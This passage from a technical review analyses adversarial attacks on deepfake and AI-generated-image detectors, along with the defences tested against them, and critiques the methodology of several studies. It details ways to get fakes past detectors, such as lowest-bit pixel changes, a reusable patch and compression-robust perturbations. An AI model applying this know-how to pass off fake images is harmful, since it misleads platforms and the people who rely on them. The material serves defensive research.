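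White-box C&W still reduced accuracy to 0.0% at every strength except λ = 5,000, where accuracy was 2.2%. This does not prove that the improvement under FGSM was gradient masking, since an attack with no limit on the size of its perturbation can always make a larger change. Gandhi and Jain did not run PGD with ε = 0.02, which would have been the natural check. They also left VGG out of the defence experiments because the C&W attack took too long.

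Woods and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty strong enough to make a network robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, one of their robust networks classified 68.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary one. Gandhi and Jain's regularised detectors lost no accuracy on average. This may be because separating one generator's fakes from photographs is an easier task, or because the penalty changed the detectors very little.

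### Rebuilding the image with an untrained network

The second defence tries to remove the perturbation from the image without changing the detector's loss. It uses Deep Image Prior, a restoration technique that Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) described in *Deep Image Prior*. The technique takes an image-generating network f with random weights θ, gives it a fixed input z of random noise, and adjusts the weights until the output resembles one damaged picture, which is the only image used to train it.

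With enough iterations, the network can reproduce nearly any picture, including the damage. It is useful because convolutional networks of this kind learn the structure of natural images quickly and random noise slowly, so stopping early gives a picture with most of the content and little of the noise. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a heavily compressed JPEG file, the blocky artefacts were gone after 2,400 iterations but had returned after 50,000.

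Gandhi and Jain treated the adversarial perturbation as the damage. For an attacked image x_adv, they minimised

MSE(f(θ, z), x_adv)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The defence works as follows:

1. Start the generating network with random weights.
2. Adjust the weights for 6,000 iterations to make the output resemble the submitted image.
3. Give the output at that point to the ResNet detector and use its answer.

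They chose iteration 6,000 after trying a range from 2,500 to 7,500, and they do not mention using a separate set of images to choose it. Stopping too early leaves a real photograph too blurred for the detector to recognise as real, and stopping too late brings the perturbation back. In the FGSM example they plot, the detector's output stayed close to "fake" until about iteration 5,000, then began to rise towards "real", but at 6,000 it was still correctly on the "fake" side.

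The researchers first trained ResNet for ten more epochs with about 40% of the images blurred, because the rebuilt images are slightly blurry. This did not make the detector itself more robust. Without the rebuilding step, its accuracy on fakes was 2.2% under white-box FGSM and 17.0% under transferred FGSM, both lower than before the extra training.

The test sample had 100 images, ten from each of ten categories. All were images that the retrained ResNet classified correctly in their unaltered form. The table groups the categories and gives the number classified correctly. The threshold is the probability of "real" above which an image counts as real:

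| Images | Number | No defence | Defence, threshold 0.5 | Defence, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked fakes that fooled ResNet | 40 | 0 | 40 | 38 |
| Attacked fakes that did not | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Unaltered fakes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unaltered real photographs | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Accuracy was 97.0% at both thresholds. The most impressive result is in the first row, where the defence recovered at least 38 of 40 fakes that had passed as real. The overall accuracy is less informative because 90 of the 100 images were fakes, so a detector that called every image fake would have scored 90%.

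Only the ten real photographs can show whether rebuilding makes every image look fake. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector classified three of them as fake. With so few images, a 95% confidence interval for the share of real photographs classified correctly runs from about 35% to 93%. The AUC of 99.2% is more encouraging, but it depends on the same ten photographs. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 corrected two of the three errors, but the detector then classified two fakes attacked with white-box FGSM as real.

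Under the white-box C&W attack, the retrained ResNet correctly classified only 0.1% of fakes, or about one image in a test set of 1,250. But the sample includes ten fakes that it still classified correctly after this attack, and Gandhi and Jain do not explain where these came from.

Rebuilding one image took about 30 minutes on an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor, so Gandhi and Jain tested only 100. The full test set of 2,500 images would have taken about 52 days. A platform that screens many uploads could not spend half an hour on each, whereas an attacker using FGSM needs only one gradient computation per image. Gandhi and Jain acknowledge the problem and leave faster methods to future work.

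They report no adaptive attack on the defence. Their attacker computed every perturbation on a detector alone, without accounting for the rebuilding step. An attacker who knew about this step would look for a perturbation that the generating network reproduces before iteration 6,000, perhaps a smooth change spread over large areas instead of a fine pattern of signs. Computing an exact gradient through 6,000 iterations would take a lot of work, but an attacker might approximate it by replacing the rebuilding step with a simple blur. Woods and colleagues made the same complaint about a denoising defence that won a robustness competition in 2017, because it had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks aimed at an undefended network.

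## Repeated gradient steps against published detectors

Gandhi and Jain trained the detectors they attacked and took all their fakes from one generator. Two other 2020 studies attacked published detectors built by other researchers. Carlini and Farid attacked detectors of computer-generated images, and Hussain and colleagues attacked detectors of manipulated face videos. Both studies used repeated gradient steps, so neither tested one-step FGSM.

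### A detector for unfamiliar generators

Carlini and Farid's main target was the ResNet-50 network from *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). Its developers trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from a generator called ProGAN, and they blurred and JPEG-compressed training images to prepare it for ordinary image processing. It also recognised fakes from ten other generators. Its AUC was 0.97 on the 94,036 images its developers had released, and stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring.

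The first attack resembles the C&W attack, but it lowers the detector's single score for "fake" instead of the gap between two logits. Each run took 1,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that uses the sizes of the slopes as well as their signs. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, perturbations with a 2-norm of 0.02 got 50% of the fakes past the detector, and those with a 2-norm of 0.1 got 99.9% past. Carlini and Farid call the 50% result chance performance, although random guessing with 5% false alarms would catch only 5% of the fakes.

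They say an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture and image size needs a distortion over 16 times larger before it falls to chance, but in their discussion they put the ratio at roughly ten. They cite Carlini and Wagner for the larger figure, whose average distortion for Inception v3 was 0.32, or 16 times 0.02. If the comparison rests on that average, it uses a different architecture and larger images. Either ratio would still make the detector far more fragile than the object classifier.

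### Changes of one grey level

A perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.02, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each value by about 1/76 of a grey level, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store. Carlini and Farid therefore adapted the attack to change pixel values by at most 1/255. After each run they restored the pixels that had changed least, barred them from further change, and ran the attack again on the rest.

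Changing the lowest-order bit of 1% of the pixels (about 500) got half of the fakes past the detector. The share rose to 71.3% with 2% of the pixels and 89.7% with 4%, and nearly all of the fakes got through with just under 11%. A similar attack worked on another published detector, which looks for regularities in an image's frequency spectrum and also identifies the generator. Its detection rate for ProGAN images fell from 99% to 0% when the attack changed half of the pixels by one bit.

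Another attack fixes the size of the change and lowers the "fake" score as far as possible, as FGSM and PGD do. Changing the lowest-order bit of 40% of the pixels cut the ResNet-50 detector's AUC from 0.966 to 0.27. When the attack could change the lowest bit of every pixel, the AUC fell to 0.0005. The 40% result isn't directly comparable with the previous one, in which 11% of the pixels were enough, because the two use different measures. If an attack brought every fake to just below the threshold, they would all pass, but the AUC would still be about 0.95.

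These attacks took less than 0.1 seconds per image. An attacker can avoid computing a new attack for each image by making one visible patch of 24 by 24 pixels and pasting it onto any fake. This patch cut the AUC to 0.085.

### Transfer from a weaker surrogate

For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own ResNet-18 detector on at least a million images, again using ProGAN for the fakes. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the target. They used this surrogate to compute image changes of at most 1/255, which reduced its own AUC to 0.003 and the target's to 0.22.

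An attacker therefore doesn't need a surrogate as accurate as the target. But the two detectors were similar, since both were ResNets trained on ProGAN images. An attacker who guessed the wrong generator might do worse. The low average transfer rate that Mamede and colleagues found suggests that detectors can differ much more than these two did, although a success rate and an AUC are not directly comparable.

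Carlini and Farid also point out that a real adversary has easier options. Someone who needs a portrait for a false profile can use any convincing face. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, uploading different portraits until one passes takes ten attempts on average. The detector's developers had raised the same problem.

### Why a detector might be so fragile

One plausible explanation, which Carlini and Farid did not test, is that detectors rely on a very small signal. The outline of a dog can change thousands of pixel values by tens of grey levels. The "detectable fingerprints" described in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* may change pixel values by only one or two levels.

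Suppose a generator adds a fixed pattern of +a and −a to the pixel values, and a detector calls an image fake if the measured strength of this pattern exceeds a/2. Subtracting half of the pattern brings any fake to the threshold. The change needed per pixel depends only on a, so if a is one grey level, the attacker needs half a level.

Object classifiers also use faint features, as Ilyas and colleagues showed, and small perturbations fool them too. But these classifiers can also use visible features, which an attacker has to outweigh because the perturbation budget is too small to erase them. A detector may have few visible features to use in a realistic fake.

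Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations that fooled the ResNet-50 detector on 2,000 fakes and found a highly regular pattern aligned with JPEG's grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks. They suspected that a JPEG artefact in the training data caused the pattern, but had not confirmed it. If they were right, the detector had partly learned to recognise how a file had been compressed, which an attacker can disguise without visibly changing the picture.

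This explanation is compatible with the detector's good results after compression and blurring. Its training had included both operations, and ordinary processing isn't aimed at its weaknesses. Someone who has the gradient may still be able to easily cancel a faint trace that survives a blur.

The explanation may also cover why Carlini and Farid had to change nearly seven times as many pixels to make real photographs pass as fake as they did for the reverse. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Matters*, found a similar difference in transfer attacks. They computed perturbations on one detector of generated faces and tried them on six others, using FGSM at 5.5/255 and a ten-step attack with momentum at 6/255. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, which excludes errors made without an attack:

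| Detector | Fakes, FGSM | Fakes, ten steps | Real faces, FGSM | Real faces, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate itself | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Network 2 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| Network 3 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Network 4 | 58.9 | 63.4 | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| Network 5 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Network 6 | 72.5 | 81.2 | 48.8 | 81.9 |
| Colour statistics, no deep network | 97.6 | 98.6 | 0 | 0 |

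For all six detectors, FGSM transferred better on fakes than on real faces, and the ten-step attack did so for five. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that hiding a fake only requires weakening traces that several detectors use, while making a photograph look fake requires adding traces that the target detector also uses.

Unlike the other two, this study directly tests one-step FGSM. One step got every fake past the surrogate and reduced the other detectors' detection of fakes nearly as much as ten steps with a slightly larger budget. On fakes from a newer generator, StyleGAN2, the advantage of more steps was greater for some detectors but not all. For example, Network 6 lost only 2.6 points under FGSM and 23.3 under the ten-step attack, while the detector based on colour statistics lost 62.5 points under FGSM and 41.0 under ten steps.

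### Face videos, one frame at a time

Hussain and colleagues attacked XceptionNet and MesoNet, two of the best detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of face videos manipulated by four methods. Both detectors classify each frame separately. A face tracker crops the face, and the network receives a resized copy. The attack computes gradients back through the resizing, alters the crop and pastes it back into the frame.

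It minimises a loss on the two logits:

loss(x′) = max(Z_fake(x′) − Z_real(x′), 0)

Hussain and colleagues' attack uses the same loss function as Gandhi and Jain's C&W attack with κ = 0. Each step uses the sign of the gradient to move every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. The attack stops when the detector labels the frame as real, or after 100 steps, and the total change to any pixel value may not exceed 16/255. Hussain and colleagues chose gradient signs for speed, because a video can have thousands of frames.

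On uncompressed frames, the average success rate was 99.05%. This rate counts every fake frame that the detector labelled as real, including those it would have missed without the attack. Such errors were rare for XceptionNet but not for MesoNet, whose accuracy without an attack ranged from 76.6% to 89.6%, depending on the manipulation method.

The average largest change to any pixel value was 0.004 for XceptionNet, or about 1/255. Since each step is 1/255, most frames must have passed after a single step. For a detector with two classes, lowering the gap between the logits and raising the cross-entropy loss give the same gradient signs, so the attack's first step is identical to FGSM at ε = 1/255. Hussain and colleagues give no success rate for one step, but judging by their distortion figures, it would probably have been high against XceptionNet. For MesoNet, the average largest change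 was 0.007, or nearly two steps.

A detector that examines seven consecutive frames together was harder to fool. The attack still succeeded every time on uncompressed video, but the average change was 0.037, about nine times that for XceptionNet. Some detectors are thus much easier to fool than others, although this one used a different dataset.

When Hussain and colleagues saved the altered videos as MJPEG, which compresses every frame as a JPEG image, the success rate fell to 58.46% for XceptionNet and 92.72% for MesoNet. They then changed the attack to withstand such processing. At each step, it applies 12 random transformations to the frame, including blur, noise, small shifts, and shrinking followed by enlargement. It then follows the gradient of the average loss over the results, so the perturbation has to work on all the transformed versions. The revised attack succeeded on at least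 about 98% of compressed frames for both detectors, and on over 80% when the videos were heavily compressed with H.264, the usual format for online video.

Much of the improvement came from larger perturbations. The table compares the attacks on what appears to be XceptionNet in all four rows:

| Attack | Average largest change | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.004 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
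| Plain, larger change | 0.008 | 99.85% | 74.69% |
| With random transformations | 0.008 | 99.91% | 84.96% |
| With random transformations | 0.013 | 99.91% | 98.23% |

With perturbations of equal size, the transformations added about 10 percentage points of the total gain of almost 40. Doubling the size of the plain perturbation added 16 points.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, extended the work to four detectors from the top three teams in a competition hosted by Facebook. Perturbations made against one detector with the plain attack fooled the others 12% to 94% of the time. With random transformations the range was 33.5% to 99%, but the perturbations were again larger. In the plain attack, the surrogate that needed the largest perturbations also produced the ones that transferred best. Hussain and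 colleagues take this surrogate to be the more robust detector. The size of the perturbations may be enough to explain the better transfer.

### What rounding and compression remove

Saving an image as an 8-bit file rounds away any change smaller than half a grey level, including nearly all of the 1/76-level changes in Carlini and Farid's first attack.

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds patterns instead of single pixels. It separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 values, and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 75, the usual brightness steps range from 5 for some coarse patterns to about 60 for the finest.

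An irregular perturbation of one grey level changes each strength by about 1. This is less than half the smallest step, so rounding usually removes the change. A perturbation of five levels changes each strength by about 5, which often survives rounding in the coarse patterns but rarely in the fine ones.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, measured this for one-step FGSM on an ImageNet classifier that labelled 58% of unaltered photographs correctly:

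| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy after JPEG at quality 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression restored about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest budget but only about 16% at the largest. To test whether any disturbance of the same size would help, the researchers randomly shuffled the pixel changes made by compression and added them to the attacked images. Accuracy dropped to 7% at ε = 1/255, so compression helps because of the particular pattern it removes.

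The number of steps matters too. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on paper and photographed them with a phone. They chose images that Inception v3 had classified correctly before the attack and confidently misclassified after it. The table gives the share that the network classified correctly again in the photograph:

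| ε | FGSM | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 49.5% | 80.8% |
| 4/255 | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| 8/255 | 14.6% | 64.7% |
| 16/255 | 5.1% | 60.0% |

The gap at 16/255 was smaller for randomly chosen images, at 12.5% against 40.4%. FGSM images also survived blur, noise and JPEG compression better than iterated ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks find subtler perturbations, which processing destroys more easily.

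### A single step at the full budget

FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by ε, even when a fraction of that would fool the detector. At Gandhi and Jain's ε of 0.02, a value of 100 moves to 105.1, and rounding to 105 removes only 2% of the change. The step is about five times the average change that got frames past XceptionNet. The extra change has no benefit on an uncompressed file, but it should help the perturbation survive compression. Results for object classifiers support this, as does the effect of doubling the change to XceptionNet's frames, but neither Carlini and Farid nor Hussain and colleagues tested it with FGSM.

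The surplus also makes the attack easier to see. Wang and colleagues found that FGSM usually shifts a pixel's red, green and blue values in the same direction. This mostly changes brightness, which people notice more readily than a change in colour, especially on the large smooth areas of a face. JPEG generally preserves brightness in more detail than colour, which probably helps the perturbation survive compression.

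Compression can also help an attacker by damaging the evidence of manipulation. According to *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of detection in low-resolution images, repeated compression and resizing weaken or remove the subtle cues that detectors need. Carlini and Farid found that resizing, cropping or recompression alone often lowers the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. A test of attacks on compressed images, such as the later tests on social-media processing, therefore needs a control group of fakes compressed the same way but not perturbed. Hussain and colleagues' success rates for compressed video include any frames that compression alone would have got past the detector.

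## The 2026 benchmark of five deepfake detectors

In January 2026, Serrano and colleagues at the French defence and technology company Thales tested one-step FGSM and two other attacks, PGD and the newer FPBA, on five published detector designs. They then retrained the detectors on attacked images and repeated the tests.

### Detectors, faces and budget

The detectors come from a software library that Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *DeepfakeBench*. The library has three types of detector. Naive detectors are ordinary image classifiers trained on real and fake faces, spatial detectors add a method for finding particular traces in the pixels, and frequency detectors look at the image's frequency spectrum. The backbone in the table is the main network, which turns an image into features that a final layer classifies.

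| Detector | Type | Method | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Naive | Classifies the face directly | Xception |
| UCF | Spatial | Separates traces shared by many manipulation methods from traces of a single method and from the content of the picture | Xception |
| RECCE | Spatial | Learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them | Its own design |
| SPSL | Frequency | Looks for distortions that enlarging and blending leave in the phase of the spectrum | Xception |
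| SRM | Frequency | Combines the picture with a filtered copy that keeps only fine noise | Xception |

All five detectors were trained on a lightly compressed version of FaceForensics++. Serrano and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all frames of a video in the same part. They also tested the detectors on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were all made with one face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ does not include. Without an attack, the average AUC was 0.954 on FaceForensics++ and 0.798 on Celeb-DF-V2. Such drops are normal for deepfake detectors. In Yan and colleagues' tests, Xception's AUC fell from 0.964 on FaceForensics++ to 0.737 on Celeb-DF-V2.

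Every attack had a perturbation budget of 9/255. PGD started at a random point within the budget and took four steps of 4/255. Together, these steps can move a pixel value by 16/255, nearly the full 18/255 between the budget's two limits. Serrano and colleagues chose the number of steps by checking how many PGD needed to reach the edge of the budget.

### FPBA, an attack through the frequency spectrum

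Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) introduced the frequency-based post-train Bayesian attack (FPBA) in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*. They designed it to fool detectors of all kinds of AI-generated images and tested it on faces as an additional experiment, although Serrano and colleagues describe it as designed to fool deepfake detectors.

Diao and colleagues had noticed that different detectors respond to different parts of the spectrum, so a perturbation fitted to one surrogate may miss the frequencies that another detector uses. Their attack imitates other detectors by randomly changing the spectrum before it computes each gradient. One step works as follows:

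1. Add faint random noise to the image and convert the result into wave patterns of the kind JPEG uses.
2. Multiply the strength of each pattern by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and convert the result back into pixels.
3. Compute the loss gradient for this distorted copy, and average over five such copies.
4. Add the gradient for the undistorted image.
5. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of the sum.

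The attack also varies the surrogate. It freezes the trained surrogate and attaches several small networks to it. If f(x) stands for the surrogate's features and h for its final layer, the new logits are

h(f(x)) + g(f(x))

where g is one of the small networks. A sampling algorithm draws the weights of each g from those that fit the training data well, which is the "Bayesian" part. The attacker thus gets several slightly different surrogates without retraining the large one, and averages their gradients.

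With three small networks and five distorted copies, each step uses 3 × (5 + 1) = 18 gradients. Serrano and colleagues ran four steps, or 72 gradients per image, compared with four for PGD and one for FGSM.

Diao and colleagues tested how much the frequency gradient helps the attack transfer to other detectors. Against a detector with a different convolutional architecture from the surrogate's, the attack succeeded 71.5% of the time with only the pixel gradient, 91.0% with only the frequency gradient and 96.2% with both. Against a vision transformer, which differs more from the surrogate, the rates were 11.0%, 16.9% and 21.0%.

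### Four cases of attacker knowledge

The "DUMB" in the title of the Thales paper stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) proposed the scheme in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. It has eight cases, because the attacker's surrogate may or may not match the target in training data, architecture and class balance (the proportion of the two classes in training). Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended it to adversarially trained targets in *DUMB and DUMBer*. Serrano and colleagues kept the class balance the same, leaving four cases.

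| Attack | Same model, FaceForensics++ | Other model, FaceForensics++ | Same model, Celeb-DF | Other model, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

These are success rates averaged over the five detectors. When the attack on FaceForensics++ images was computed on the detector itself, the detector still classified more than a quarter of them correctly after one step, but almost none after four.

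PGD also transferred much better than FGSM, at 89.8% versus 56.5%. Kurakin and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the single-step attack transferred slightly better. One reason may be that four large steps from a random start fit the surrogate's details less closely than many small steps do.

Another possible reason is that FGSM starts at the original image, where a detector's gradient may be misleading. Diao and colleagues tested this on detectors of faces generated by StyleGAN2, counting only images the detectors had classified correctly. An iterated FGSM attack with ten steps and no random start succeeded in 67.5% of cases against the detector it was computed on. PGD, which in their setup differs only in its random start, succeeded every time. Diao and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking. If gradient masking also affects the Thales detectors, Tramèr and colleagues'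 random-step version of FGSM would probably do better than 71.7% while still computing only one gradient.

The benchmark's figures for FPBA may be too low. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, FPBA fooled the surrogate model in 99.6% of cases on average, and on face images it transferred to other models about as well as PGD. They ran ten steps, whereas Serrano and colleagues ran four and wrote their own version from the published pseudo-code. Serrano and colleagues also report that FPBA was especially effective against frequency-based detectors, but their detailed tables cover only retrained detectors. Diao and colleagues, however, found that FPBA's lead over other attacks disappeared against frequency-based detectors.

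### Celeb-DF: errors that need no attack

The success rates include images that the detector had misclassified before the attack. Serrano and colleagues do not report how many, but the AUC allows a rough estimate. If the scores of real and fake images follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.954 misclassifies about 12% of images at the best threshold, and one with an AUC of 0.798 misclassifies about 28%. A threshold suited to FaceForensics++ would probably misclassify a larger share of Celeb-DF images than these estimates.

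On these assumptions, 28 points of FGSM's 48.4% on Celeb-DF were errors the detector made before the attack, and the attack caused the other 20 or so. It therefore changed the answer for about 28% of the images that the detector had classified correctly. The same calculation lowers the FaceForensics++ figure from 71.7% to about 68%. FGSM was therefore much less effective on the unfamiliar faces than the two published rates suggest.

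Serrano and colleagues conclude from rates of around 50% that an attacker does not need access to the defender's data distribution, but their design cannot show this because every surrogate and every target in the Thales study was trained on FaceForensics++. Only the attacked images came from elsewhere, so the cross-dataset columns measure attacks on faces unfamiliar to both models. In the scheme of Alecci and colleagues, a dataset mismatch means that the surrogate and target were trained on different data, and Marchiori and colleagues accordingly trained separate models on photographs collected through Bing and through Google.

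The "same model, Celeb-DF" column therefore describes a white-box attack. The attacker has the detector's exact weights, as in the first column, and only the pictures are new. PGD succeeded only 65.1% of the time, although it should succeed almost every time, whether or not the earlier errors count. A detector is usually less certain about unfamiliar images, which makes its classifications easier to change.

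For all three attacks, perturbations from other models were slightly more effective on Celeb-DF than perturbations from the target itself, which also suggests misleading gradients or a faulty test. The paper does not discuss either oddity. A rate of about 65% on Celeb-DF would make sense if successes counted only images classified correctly before the attack while the total included all images, but the rate on FaceForensics++ would then have to be well below 99.6%. Until someone finds the cause, the Celeb-DF figures are weak evidence about transfer.

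Mamede and colleagues did vary the training data, training each of their 60 detectors either on one family of manipulations, such as face swaps, or on a mixture. They compared pairs of detectors that were alike in other respects. Under AutoAttack, perturbations transferred 3.2 percentage points more often between detectors trained on the same family than between detectors trained on different families. The difference was 19.0 points under their other attack, which uses a loss like Carlini and Wagner's and averages the gradient over small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Whether an attacker needs the defender's data thus depends a good deal on the attack.

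### How different the other models were

PGD's transfer rate of 89.8% on FaceForensics++ is far above anything in Mamede and colleagues' study, which used almost the same budget and found average rates of 7.2% under AutoAttack and 19.5% under the attack with random rotations. The Thales figure is higher partly because it includes errors the detectors made before the attack, but these add at most 12 points if the estimate above is right.

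A larger part of the difference probably comes from the choice of detectors. Four of the five Thales detectors have an Xception backbone in Yan and colleagues' library, so 12 of the 20 pairs of surrogate and target share one. Among Mamede and colleagues' detectors, a shared backbone raised transfer by 22.3 points under AutoAttack and 13.5 under the other attack. Shared pretraining, where both detectors start from weights learned on the same earlier task, raised it by 9.4 and 21.3 points, respectively. The five Thales detectors were also trained on the same images.

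The "other model" in the Thales table is therefore often closely related to the target, so the table is most relevant to an attacker who knows that the target is one of the well-known public designs. The figures from Mamede and colleagues are a better guide for an attacker who knows less. Mamede and colleagues also calculated an upper bound for an attacker who has neither the target's backbone nor its complete set of training fakes. For 64.5% of the fakes that a target had caught, a perturbation from at least one of the remaining surrogates succeeded under one of the two attacks. Like their other upper bound, this one assumes that the attacker gets feedback from the target.

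### Retraining on attacked images

Hussain and colleagues had already recommended adversarial training for deepfake detectors in 2020. *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* (2021) used it mainly to help detectors recognise fakes from unfamiliar generators, and replaced the usual pixel perturbations with adversarially chosen blur. In *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning* (2024), Khan, Chen and colleagues added a training term that encourages a video detector to compute similar features from an image and its attacked version. They report better results than with standard adversarial training.

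Serrano and colleagues used a simple method from Marchiori and colleagues. They retrained each detector from scratch on a mix of 80% unaltered and 20% attacked images. They appear to have computed the attacked images once, using the original detectors, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed them throughout training.

The retrained detectors performed about as well as before on unaltered images. The average AUC on FaceForensics++ stayed between 0.943 and 0.955, and on Celeb-DF it rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. The rise fits the idea behind *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* that adversarial training can help detectors recognize unfamiliar fakes. Accuracy may have held up because the share of attacked images was small. When Diao and colleagues tried PGD training on detectors of AI-generated images, it failed to converge.

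The next table gives success rates on FaceForensics++ for perturbations computed on the original detector of the same design. The averages over the five detectors follow from the figures for each one:

| Training attack | FGSM | PGD | FPBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| FGSM | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% | 20.2% |
| FPBA | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% | 28.6% |

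Each detector almost completely resisted the attack it had trained on but only partly resisted the other two. PGD training lowered PGD's success rate from 99.6% to 0.1% and the average over all three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2%. Serrano and colleagues report a drop from 99.6% to 20.2%, but this compares the rate for PGD alone before training with the three-attack average after it.

### Resisting PGD without resisting FGSM

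The averages conceal large differences between the detectors:

| Detector | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.05% | 53.8% | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| UCF | 0.3% | 51.8% | 0.01% | 24.1% |
| SPSL | 0.2% | 67.6% | 0.14% | 42.7% |
| SRM | 1.4% | 7.9% | 0.03% | 40.2% |
| RECCE | 0.05% | 72.0% | 0.01% | 41.4% |

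Detectors trained on FGSM still fail under PGD, as the 2016 ImageNet experiments would suggest. SRM is an exception, with a rate of only 7.9%, and the paper does not explain why.

The failures of the PGD-trained detectors are harder to reconcile with robustness. The 9/255 budget includes FGSM perturbations of that size, so if PGD training had made SPSL robust to everything within the budget, FGSM could not have fooled it 42.7% of the time. SPSL's rate of 0.14% under PGD therefore reflects its resistance to the kind of perturbations PGD produced on the original detector, and gives little information about other perturbations within the budget.

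By contrast, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks were less accurate under PGD than under FGSM, but the researchers computed both attacks on the trained network itself. When the perturbations are computed on a different network, neither attack is optimized against the target, and FGSM can be the stronger one. The perturbations also differ, because four PGD steps from a random start leave many values short of the limits that FGSM reaches.

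Testing a detector against transferred perturbations therefore requires running more than just the strongest attack. In this benchmark, four of the five detectors had weaknesses that FGSM exposed and the PGD test missed almost entirely.

### Attacks on the original detectors

All the test perturbations, before and after retraining, came from the five original detectors. The "same model" figures for a retrained detector therefore measure a transfer attack from its own earlier version. Serrano and colleagues nevertheless describe the lowest of these figures as the result of a "total white box case". An attacker with the retrained weights would compute a new gradient, but Serrano and colleagues did not test this.

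Marchiori and colleagues deliberately made the same choice to test how well adversarial training protects against attackers who cannot see the target. The question is reasonable, since a company might publish a detector and later deploy a retrained version, leaving attackers with only the old one. Their results are weak evidence about robustness in the sense used by Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network, trained and tested at 8/255, still misclassified half of the images under a fresh PGD attack.

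Some of the attack success rates are too low to reflect ordinary robustness. The FGSM-trained detectors misclassified 0.4% of the FGSM images, but their AUC on unaltered images was 0.949, which is much too low for a similar error rate. They therefore classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet and attributed it to label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label.

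With two classes and a fixed surrogate, the attack pushes every real image towards "fake" on the original detector and every fake towards "real". A retrained detector that recognises the perturbation can therefore classify the image as the opposite of the class it was pushed towards. PGD made the original detectors wrong 99.6% of the time, so reversing their answers on PGD images would be right 99.6% of the time. Serrano and colleagues did not test whether their retrained detectors learned to do this. An easy test would be to compute perturbations with deliberately wrong labels, which should make the retrained detectors fail if they did.

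The rates for other surrogates also suggest that the detectors learned to recognise particular perturbations. Before retraining, perturbations from a surrogate of the same design as the detector had an average success rate of 85.7% on FaceForensics++, compared with 68.7% for those from other designs. After training on all three attacks, the rates were 1.1% and 20.1%. A general drop in sensitivity to small changes would probably not protect a detector so much better against perturbations from its own earlier version than against those from other designs.

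Serrano and colleagues report that they saw no catastrophic overfitting, citing the stable AUC on unaltered images. But catastrophic overfitting is a loss of resistance to PGD, which AUC on unaltered images doesn't measure. Checking for it would require a PGD attack on the retrained detector.

### More attacks and more surrogates

Serrano and colleagues tried eleven mixtures of training attacks in all. Some contained two or three attacks, and some contained perturbations computed on several detectors. The attacked images always made up 20% of the training set. With three attacks and five surrogates, each combination supplied only 1.3% of the images. The table gives the average success rate over FGSM, PGD and FPBA:

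| Training attack | Same model, FaceForensics++ | Other model, FaceForensics++ | Same model, Celeb-DF | Other model, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several surrogates | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
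| FPBA, several surrogates | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
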